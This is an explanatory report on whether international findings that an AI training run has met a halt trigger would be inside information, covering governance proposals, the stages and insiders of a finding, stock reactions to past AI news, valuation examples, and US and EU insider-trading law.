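# International AI capability findings as market-moving material nonpublic information

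## What would an international finding be, and who would know of it before the public?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would let an outside body stop a company from training a model that turns out to be too capable. Anyone who learned of such a decision early could make money from it, because the companies that build the largest models, and those that supply their chips and rent them computers, are among the most valuable on the stock market. Securities law has long dealt with people who trade on secrets, but those secrets are typically mergers or profit warnings known to directors or bankers, whereas the people who know of a decision to stop training might be inspectors, diplomats or data-centre engineers.

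A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer is the company or state project that carries out the run, and even it can only partly foresee the result. A halt trigger is a capability level, agreed in advance, at which a run must stop; one candidate is the ability to do AI research without human help. A finding is the international body's formal decision that a run has or has not met a halt trigger. A finding that a run has not met one is also news if investors know that inspectors have been examining the company's newest model.

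### How near the idea is

No international body makes findings of this kind today, but demand for something like it grew quickly during 2026, partly from inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories say the world lacks those tools, and their statement includes no trigger, inspectorate or procedure.

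Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet the legislation he outlined comes close to a national halt trigger. It would let the government block internal training runs as well as product releases, and he favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety and security have caught up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes both passages and finds them too weak; he would rather pause AI research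 soon and negotiate an international deal. Amodei's position is still coherent, because one can oppose stopping everybody for years and want the power to stop a single run for a stated reason.

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and had published its own list of options in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents four options. The first is a temporary pause on all capability gains. The second and third let training resume. The second requires companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for serving customers and for safety work done in the open, and the third bars them from using models above a certain capability to automate AI research. The fourth sets a limit on risk, for instance less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. The options were written for the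 United States, but the authors hope they will grow into international pacing.

Advance knowledge of a finding would be worth very different amounts under these options. An auditor checking that 70% of a company's computing power went to customers would be measuring a quantity. The authors' best guess for the capability cap also relies on a count, since companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A ceiling on risk would require judgement, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are practically unavoidable in the present state of risk assessment. Outsiders can't work out the result of such a call beforehand, so early knowledge would be worth most under a risk ceiling.

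The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body under an Executive Council that would at first consist of those two states. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The draft's main limits apply to computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetical steps of a computation. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to reach the lower figure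 and about two years to reach the higher. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas operations are easy to count.

One clause does depend on capability. If monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers it safe to continue. This is very nearly a finding, but no agreed level defines "worrisome". The clause would also seldom affect a listed company's flagship model, because the treaty would already have banned runs of that size. The run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was three times the upper limit. A finding that matters to markets would arise under a looser regime, in which large runs continue until they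 meet a trigger.

### The stages of a finding

Nobody has written rules of procedure for a halt trigger. The stages below are inferred from the mechanisms in the draft treaty and from how regulators usually reach decisions against companies.

| Stage | What happens | Who newly learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring data, a whistleblower or an intelligence service points to a run | The informant; the body's duty staff; any government that shares the data |
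| Inspection | Inspectors go to the data centre, or those already there ask for records | Inspectors; site staff; the developer's security and legal teams |
| Evaluation | Specialists test a saved copy of the model | Evaluators and their contractors; the engineers who hand over the copy |
| Draft finding | Technical staff write up the results and recommend an answer | Drafters, lawyers and translators; the head of the body |
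| Developer's reply | The developer reads the draft and contests it | Executives and directors; outside lawyers; officials of its home state |
| Decision | Delegates of the member states approve, amend or veto | Delegates; the ministries in their capitals that instruct them |
| Halt order | The developer and the owner of the machines must stop the run | The cloud provider's managers and engineers; most of the developer's research staff |

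The actual procedure would be less orderly, mainly because the technical body that Scher and colleagues describe must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the two leading governments, the United States and China. Both would therefore learn of an alert at about the same time as the body's own staff, long before their delegates had anything to vote on. Each government would presumably decide for itself how widely to circulate the news. The body could keep a register of its own insiders, but it could hardly keep one for two intelligence services. Amodei mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be a first channel between the two governments.

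The inspectors also represent governments, and people on loan from a ministry tend to stay in contact with it. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors are present in the data centre, and each must approve a monitored run in writing before it starts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the same draft, likewise envisages a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries.

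A government that suspects a hidden training run can ask for a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council must approve by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to open the site, during which officials may watch it and search the people and vehicles that leave. The inspected state and the requesting state must both accept the members of the team, so at least two governments learn of the inspection and who will carry it out. A trader could notice officials searching cars outside a data centre without having a source inside the body, but would still have to guess the result.

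The developer may well know first. Its researchers test their own models during training and could see a capability approaching a trigger before any evaluator did. The teams are large. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, 1,135 in Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper. Not all of them would see the decisive test, but most of a team would learn of a halt order within hours, if only because the work stopped. The body would hold sensitive material even before anything went wrong, because the treaty requires governments to report every run above the lower limit in advance, including its code, data and estimated size. Together, those reports would show what the industry planned to train and when.

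A complaint stays secret for days during the reply stage. Under the treaty's dispute procedure, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The government would have to get the answer from the company, so ministry officials, executives and outside lawyers would all be reading the same papers while the developer's shares kept trading. A company facing the loss of its main project would probably ask for more than five days.

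The decision and the halt order also need not follow the table's order. In the draft treaty, the technical body issues the pause, and either member of the Council can veto it. A run could stop on Monday and resume on Thursday because one member vetoed the pause, which would give insiders two events to trade on. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could also tighten the limits on computing power immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Tighter limits would stop runs without a finding about any of them, and people who knew of the change early would be in much the same position as people who knew of a finding.

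Someone then has to switch off the machines. A developer that rents computing power usually rents it from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. The hyperscaler's engineers would see thousands of chips go idle, and its managers would know that a large customer might soon need less computing power.

The public would learn of a finding last, if at all. The draft treaty allows the technical body to share detailed information with the public when its head considers that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This test is about safety, not about protecting an investor who buys shares the morning after a secret halt order. Under such a rule, the order could stay secret for an hour or a year.

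### Which developers have shares to trade

EU law defines inside information, roughly, as precise information that is not yet public and would likely move the price of a security significantly if it were made public. US law uses the term "material nonpublic information" for information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important. The definitions overlap enough that "inside information" can refer to both, except where the laws differ.

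A finding bears most directly on the developer's own securities when the developer is an issuer, a company whose shares or bonds trade on a market. Until recently, several leading developers were private. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026; its shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, and the company raised $81.3 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had listed in June. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta have been public for many years, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong. Neither OpenAI, which has put off its listing to 2027, nor a state project has shares that investors could sell on an exchange after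 a finding, but a finding against either would matter to the shareholders of suppliers and rivals.

On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (its learned parameters) and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, whose interest is in safety, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Both can be right, since a delay that hardly changes the course of AI may still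 set one company back against its competitors, which matters to its shareholders. Anthropic chose this delay and could roughly say how long it would last, whereas a halt order would be imposed from outside with no end date.

### Outsiders who will hold similar information

Outsiders can get such knowledge without a treaty. The embedded evaluators described in Amodei's first essay have continuing access much like an employee's, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. An evaluator who sees a training run go wrong knows much of what an international inspector would know, but has no power to stop the run.

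Auditors are the next group who would know of a finding before the public. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). All but OpenAI are issuers or belong to one. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the companies accepted deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls in place by 31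 January 2027. By that second date each also aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance, so some directors would hear of a bad result too. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, so investors will not know when to expect their conclusions.

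## Which share prices would move, and in which direction?

Investors have never had to price a halt. They came closest on Monday 14 September 2026. On the Saturday before, Amodei had published his first essay on pacing the frontier, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other heads of AI companies quickly backed him. Traders had the rest of the weekend to work out who would lose from slower development before the exchanges opened.

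Investors mostly sold chipmakers. When Roytburg wrote *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) late that morning, Nvidia was down more than 3%, and its competitors Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common gauge of chip shares, had lost almost 6%. Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, even though all three build AI models. Amazon had fallen about 1.6%.

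Those were prices at about half past eleven. By the close, Nvidia had lost 3.3% and AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), so AMD had recovered part of its morning loss. Micron and Sandisk, which make memory chips, ended about 5% lower. The best closing evidence for the companies that rose is sector data. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, where Alphabet and Meta are the largest companies, gained 2.79%, while technology, which includes both Nvidia and Microsoft, lost 1.67%. Alphabet and Meta therefore probably kept their gains, but the sector figures don't show how Microsoft closed. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%.

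SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, had the largest reported fall, at 13%. OpenAI is unlisted, so selling SoftBank shares is the closest substitute for selling OpenAI. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, fell 6%. TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia, fell only 1.2%, which is hard to explain by falling demand for chips alone.

### Why the spenders rose

To explain the split, Roytburg cites Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. Alphabet and Meta spend money that Nvidia books as revenue. If AI keeps improving fast, the hyperscalers must continue building data centres to keep up. If progress slows, they can stop building and, in Luria's words, "just digest what they have". Their sales continue while their capital spending falls, which leaves them with more cash. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic,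 when the company cut back on building warehouses, kept using those it had, and saw its cash flow surge.

Luria's argument about saving on data centres fits Alphabet and Meta well but Amazon badly, since Amazon is also one of the biggest spenders and its shares fell. Perhaps investors saw Amazon more as a supplier of computing power to AI developers than as a buyer of chips. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, was optimistic about Meta for a different reason, which was that others can catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down. Both explanations fit what happened that Monday, but they would predict different reactions to a capability finding, because Luria's requires everyone to slow down and Ives's requires that only the leaders do.

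Other events may also have moved share prices that day. Brent crude passed $108 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68, about 1% up on the day, after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline in a widening Middle Eastern conflict. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and the thirty-year yield reached 5.38%. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Higher rates do the most harm to companies whose profits lie far in the future, so some of the fall in technology shares may have had nothing to do with Amodei. But high rates and expensive oil would have hurt Alphabet and Meta too, so the gap between their share price moves and the chipmakers' is better evidence of an AI effect than the fall in the index.

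An abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain, is the usual way to strip out such background. The simplest version is

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where β measures how strongly the share normally follows the market and α its average drift. If Nvidia typically moves twice as far as the S&P 500 and α is close to zero, a market fall of 0.48% would account for about 1 point of Nvidia's loss and leave an abnormal return of about −2.3%. The β of 2 is an assumption for illustration. The correction also goes slightly too far, because the market itself fell partly on the AI news.

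A larger reason for caution is that no developer had announced a moratorium on training, as Luria pointed out: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." President Trump dismissed the concern as a hoax. Investors were therefore pricing in a small chance of an event with large effects. If they saw one chance in twenty of an event that would cost a chipmaker 40% of its value, they should have marked its shares down by 2%. An actual finding would replace the chance with a fact, so the September moves are a poor guide to how far prices would move, and probably understate it.

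### The same fall with different losers

Two Chinese model releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, gave investors news about capability without any threat of a halt. Both models came close to the best American ones. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the two releases in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). The table puts his figures beside those for 14 September.

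| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 | Calls for a slowdown, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% | almost −6% (morning) |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% | −3.3% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% | almost +2% (morning) |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% | −1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% | +1.4% (morning) |
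| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% | +1.6% (morning) |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% | no figure |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% | no figure |

The broad index reacted similarly to the two releases, but quite different shares fell. Taboga traces this to what each release implied about cost. DeepSeek said training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, compared with one widely used estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek also charged customers roughly a twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's comparable model. If good models were that cheap to make, the world would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Others later doubted DeepSeek's figures, but investors had already acted on them.

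Kimi K3 brought no such surprise. Moonshot priced it as a leading product, and running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors learned that one more company could supply a model of that quality at that price. The shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and little else, fell the most. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but have other large businesses, and their shares fell 0.7% and 1.3%.

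These numbers are raw price changes, not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and the July one also overlapped with a general repricing of chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Because such events can hide an effect as easily as inflate it, Taboga doesn't treat the price falls even as upper limits on the releases' effect.

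Still, the comparison suggests that early knowledge of an AI result would be hard to trade on. In January 2025, a person who knew only that a Chinese company was about to release an excellent model might have bet against Meta, an American developer, and lost money. The timing was also hard to predict. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after analysts had published their own assessments, whereas the response to Kimi K3 was almost immediate.

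Investors can also misjudge the effect on the business at first. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, because cheaper models led people to use far more of them. A trader with inside information doesn't need to foresee that and only has to guess what other investors will do on Monday.

### Averages over many announcements

An event study measures abnormal returns over the same number of days around each of many similar announcements, then averages them. Unrelated events, such as a jump in oil prices, don't coincide with every model release, so averaging removes some of the noise they add to single cases.

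*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is the largest such study of AI releases, covering 29 by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. The economists scored each company by how closely its share price had followed the growth of AI use over the previous thirteen weeks. They measured use with records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to more than four hundred models. They compared the fifth of companies with the highest scores with the fifth with the lowest. From the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later, the high scorers outperformed the low scorers by 1.7%. After adjustment for six standard influences on share prices, such as company size and recent momentum, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases by the other developers had smaller effects.

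Most people would not think of the high scorers as AI shares. AppLovin, whose software helps makers of mobile apps advertise, has the highest score in the S&P 500. High-technology companies average close to zero, and some chip companies have negative scores. So the study shows that good news about models helps companies whose fortunes rise with AI use, but it does not necessarily help Nvidia. A halt order would presumably hurt the high scorers, because it would keep a better model from reaching the market.

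The gap also began to open before the leading developers' release dates, and it reached about 3.5% between five days before and ten days after. Rumour, good guesswork and leaks would all produce that pattern, and the averages are not enough to tell them apart. If traders already anticipate releases, they would presumably try to anticipate findings too.

News that a model can do work a company sells can lower that company's share price. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied 31 companies in February 2026, after Anthropic promoted AI agents that could modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still depend on. Gong used seven software and infrastructure companies as the benchmark. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, eight companies that earn money from maintaining or modernising old systems had an average abnormal return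 of −6.39%. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies averaged −2.61%, although cheaper modernisation ought to help them.

Those figures depend heavily on where the count starts. If it starts on 24 February instead of the trading day before, the first group lost only 0.92% and the financial companies gained 0.26%. Most of the losses came on the 23rd, when the television channel CNBC covered the story. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right for one episode and 31 companies. Still, the results make it plausible that a capability finding would lower the share prices of companies whose only link to the developer is that its model could take over their work.

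Government bonds may respond as well. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) tracked bond yields from fifteen trading days before to fifteen trading days after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Of these models, 24 were closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights secret, and 23 were open for anyone to download. Relative to their trend, yields on thirty-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. A 0.15-point change in yield changes such a bond's price by roughly 2%, which is a large move for a government bond.

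Björkegren builds on work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that bond yields fell around releases of mostly closed models. When Björkegren added open models, the overall effect was close to zero. There is no settled explanation, but investors may expect open models to lead to more borrowing and investment across the economy, or release dates may coincide with other news. The results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion. A halted model would not be released in either open or closed form, so even the direction of the bond market's response is a guess.

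### What happened when governments stepped in

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an official order against a single developer, Anthropic. It wrote to Amodei, citing national security, and barred foreign nationals from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Miami Herald, the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees. The department acted after Amazon warned officials that its researchers had used Fable 5 to extract information useful for cyberattacks. Axios' *AI+* (2026) describes a scramble in the White House that ended with Fable 5 going offline that Friday night, days after its release.

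A wider market rally hides any effect the order had on share prices. On the Sunday, Trump announced a peace agreement with Iran. On Monday the S&P 500 rose 1.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.1%, which Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributes to the deal and the accompanying fall in oil prices. Anthropic was still private, so the natural share price to check is that of Amazon, which had invested about $13 billion in the company. MetaTrader's *Stocks Settle Sharply Higher as US-Iran Peace Deal Spurs Optimism* reports that Amazon and Nvidia shares each rose more than 3%, about as much as the Nasdaq. The order could easily have reduced those gains by half a percentage point, or not at all, without the difference being detectable. It also restricted access to finished models but not training.

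The semiconductor index fell 5.7% on the Tuesday, and the next day's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gave profit-taking as the only explanation. The index had fallen almost as much on the morning of 14 September, when reporters had a dramatic story to explain it. Because chip shares move this much on days when nothing has happened in AI, attributing the whole September fall to Amodei's essay isn't justified.

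Rules that stop companies buying chips have a clearer effect on share prices. In November 2026 Washington imposed extra licensing requirements on exports of advanced AI chips to countries including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Asian technology shares fell, and one partner of Nvidia lost nearly 10%, according to International Business Times' *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (2026). A halt would affect orders less directly than such a rule, because it would act through customers who no longer needed the chips.

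### Two pieces of news at once

Investors would learn from a finding that a run had met a halt trigger that the model is very capable and that the developer must stop training it. These two pieces of news can push the same share in opposite directions. Each piece of evidence above concerns only one of them. Releases are news about capability, but they also come with a product, and the September essay was about stopping in general rather than stopping a particular model.

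The developer's share price could rise or fall. The finding would be official confirmation, from inspectors with access no analyst has, that the developer's research leads the field. If the company expected to resume work in three months, it might even be worth more after the announcement. If the halt had no end date, the confirmation would add little to the company's value, because it would have spent billions on a model it could not finish. Investors would have to judge how long the halt would last, which the inspecting body itself might not know. This uncertainty about direction also affects when the law treats a finding as inside information.

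A rival's shares would rise if the halt gave it time to catch up, as Ives argued about Meta, but fall if investors concluded that its own run would be the next to meet the trigger. Both effects are stronger for rivals closer to the halted developer. Large companies also own stakes in one another's competitors. Alphabet holds a stake in Anthropic, Microsoft holds one in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in both, as Taboga notes. A halt at Anthropic would help Alphabet's own models but reduce the value of its investment.

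The next table gives the likeliest directions. They are inferences from the mechanisms and from the episodes above, since no halt has taken place.

| Company | One developer must stop | All frontier training must stop |
|---|---|---|
| The halted developer | Down, unless investors expect a short halt | Down, though it keeps its lead |
| Rival developers | Up, unless they seem next in line | Down |
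| Chipmakers | A little down, or up if rivals order more | Sharply down |
| Hyperscalers | Mixed: less rent and a damaged investment, but a weaker rival | Unclear; lower spending may outweigh lost rent |
| Smaller cloud companies with heavy debt | Down if the developer is a main customer | Sharply down, with losses for lenders |
| Companies whose work AI could replace | Unclear: a capable model exists but isn't for sale | Probably up |

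Debt enlarges some of these moves. Shares in several neoclouds, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, came under pressure on 14 September. If one of these companies owns data centres worth $10 billion and owes $7 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $3 billion. A halt that lowered the value of the data centres by 10% would wipe out a third of that stake. If the value fell by more than 30%, the lenders would start to lose money too. The company's bonds would then move along with its shares, and someone who knew of the finding could trade in either.

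A finding that a run has not met the trigger would move prices too, by an amount that depends on what investors feared. Let a developer's shares be worth $100 if training continues and $80 if it must stop, and let investors put the chance of a halt at one in four. The shares should then trade at

0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $80 = $95.

A halt would cut the price by 15.8%, and an all-clear would raise it by 5.3%. If investors thought a halt as likely as not, the shares would trade at $90, and either outcome would move them by 11.1%, down for a halt and up for an all-clear. So early knowledge of an all-clear is worth most when the public is most worried, for instance after newspapers report an inspection.

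### How much of a supplier's business is at stake

Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its stock market debut raised about a tenth of that, so most of the money will have to come from future customers, investors and lenders. A halt order could frighten all three. One commitment, to spend $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business, was already public in June, when the Miami Herald reported it. Amazon is therefore a supplier to Anthropic as well as one of its owners.

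Under a commitment of this kind, the developer may still owe rent on the machines after it stops a training run, and it could use them to serve existing customers instead. The supplier's risk is that the developer becomes unable to pay, asks for easier terms or doesn't renew. Investors already respond to one developer's plans. Micron rose 6.8% on 22 June after announcing a strategic agreement with Anthropic, while the S&P 500 fell 0.4%, as Couto reported in *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (2026).

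A worked example shows how far the damage depends on the scope and length of a halt. Take an imaginary supplier with annual revenue of $100 billion and annual profit of $30 billion, whose shares are worth 25 times its profit, or $750 billion. It earns 10% of its revenue, $10 billion, from the developer that must stop. Frontier developers together, including that one, provide $50 billion. The other assumptions are:

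- Half of what these developers pay is for training, and the rest, for serving customers, continues.
- If only one developer stops, other customers take up 60% of what it no longer buys. If all stop, nobody does.
- Every dollar of lost revenue costs the supplier 60 cents of profit, because it saves 40 cents in costs.
- There are no taxes, and investors value a dollar of profit the same whenever it arrives within the halt.

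If the one developer stops, the supplier loses $5 billion of training revenue and recovers $3 billion of it from others, a net loss of $2 billion a year that reduces profit by $1.2 billion. If all frontier training stops, the supplier loses half of $50 billion, or $25 billion a year, and profit falls by $15 billion. A permanent halt costs shareholders 25 times as much as a one-year halt, because they had valued the shares at 25 times annual profit.

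| Scope of the halt | Revenue lost per year | Profit lost per year | Fall in share value, one-year halt | Fall in share value, permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.16% | 4% |
| All frontier training | $25 billion | $15 billion | 2% | 50% |

The supplier has the same customer in both rows, but the possible loss ranges from almost nothing to half the company. A figure such as "10% of revenue" is therefore a bad measure of exposure on its own.

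The estimate in the one-developer row also depends heavily on how much of the lost sales the supplier can replace. If the remaining frontier customers, who spend $40 billion, respond to the news by ordering 5% more, the extra $2 billion cancels the supplier's loss. They might well do this if the finding convinces them that a large prize is within reach. Even without those orders, a chipmaker with a waiting list could replace nearly all of the lost sales, while a cloud company that had built a data centre for that one developer might replace none. With no replacement, the loss of profit rises from $1.2 billion to $3 billion a year, and a permanent halt would lower the share price by 10%.

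What would probably move a supplier's shares most is the fear that one halt will lead to others. Suppose that on hearing of a one-year halt at one developer, investors see a 5% chance that it will grow into a permanent halt of all frontier training. The expected fall is then

0.95 × 0.16% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.65%,

and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the one chance in twenty. Investors would study the wording of a finding for hints about whose run comes next. People who had seen the draft would have a real advantage here. If the body could pause a whole class of runs at once, as the draft treaty allows, its staff would know whether they had recommended that while everyone else was still guessing.

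## At what stage does a finding become inside information?

If an official sold chip shares after reading a draft finding, it would probably be no defence in the United States or the European Union that the delegates had not yet voted and could still have rejected the finding. Courts in both places have held that news of an unfinished process can be sensitive, and they have refused to name a single moment when it becomes so. Their cases concerned mergers, a purchase of shares and a chairman's resignation, so applying them to a halt trigger is an inference.

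### How likely, and how large

The American definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a shareholder vote. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's shares and wanted to acquire TSC's assets in exchange for its own securities. A TSC shareholder sued because the documents sent to voters left out facts about National's influence and the terms of the deal. An appeals court treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. The fact doesn't have to change anyone's decision, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

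The total mix includes whatever investors already know. TSC's shareholders could read in the proxy statement that National owned 34% of the company and had five nominees among its ten directors. The court therefore refused to rule, without a trial, that they also needed to know that National's president chaired TSC's board. By the same reasoning, a secret test result showing that a model can do AI research would matter less if the developer had been advertising that ability for a month.

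Materiality is harder to judge when an event may never happen. Basic and Combustion Engineering discussed a merger for about two years, during which Basic publicly denied three times that anything was going on. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced in December 1978 sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how significant it would be for the company. The case concerned false denials, but the court added that the same standard applies when insiders have traded.

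A very large event can therefore become material early. The court agreed with an appeals judge, Henry Friendly, that being bought out is the most important event in a small company's life, so news of a buyout can matter even at a stage when most deals still fail. An indefinite halt might be nearly as serious for a developer that depends on one frontier model, but it would be a setback for a chipmaker with many customers. The same draft could be material to the developer's shares well before it was material to the chipmaker's.

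The court suggested estimating the probability from signs of serious interest at the top of the companies, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. The nearest equivalents for a finding would be a written recommendation from the head of the technical body and a request to the ministries for voting instructions.

### The four elements in Europe

Article 7 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) defines inside information by four elements. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a draft finding that a run has met a halt trigger.

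| Element | What it requires | A draft finding |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | It points to something that exists or may reasonably be expected, and is specific enough to allow a conclusion about its possible effect on prices | Yes, if it identifies the run |
| Not public | Investors in general do not have it | Yes, even if several governments do |
| Related to an issuer or a financial instrument | The link may be direct or indirect | Direct for a listed developer, indirect for its suppliers, rivals and part-owners |
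| Likely to affect prices significantly | A reasonable investor would be likely to use it as part of the basis for a decision | Depends on the company |

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to findings about developers with no publicly traded shares. A draft about OpenAI could be inside information about its investor SoftBank. Circulating the draft among ministries would not make it public. A&O Shearman's *EU MAR developments May 2026* (2026) notes that telling a limited group, or supplying information on request, does not meet the regulation's public disclosure requirement for issuers.

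The requirement that information be precise has caused the most litigation. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber), 28 June 2012* (2012), usually called *Geltl v Daimler*, arose from the early departure of Daimler's chairman, Mr Schrempp. He discussed his intentions with the head of the supervisory board on 17 May 2005. By 10 July the company was preparing a press release, and on 18 July the two men agreed to propose a successor. A committee backed the plan on the evening of 27 July, and the supervisory board approved it at about 9.50 the next morning. Mr Geltl and other investors had sold their shares before the announcement, after which the price rose sharply. A court in Stuttgart decided that inside information had existed only since the committee's meeting on 27 July.

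The Court of Justice held that the earlier steps could count on their own, because an intermediate step is itself an event and ignoring such steps would let people who knew of them profit at everyone else's expense. A future event also qualifies if there is a "realistic prospect" that it will happen, which excludes implausible events but doesn't require a high probability. The case concerned an older directive, but Article 7 now says that an intermediate step is inside information if it meets all four elements by itself. In July 2026 the EU published a list of the final events that start an issuer's own duty to publish, according to Ganado's *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* (2026). The definition of inside information still includes the steps before those events.

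The stages of a finding closely resemble the events at Daimler that summer. The draft corresponds to the agreement of 18 July, and a recommendation to the delegates to the committee's vote. The Court of Justice also observed that the outcome of one process can be a step in a larger one, so a finding against one developer might be a step towards halting all frontier training.

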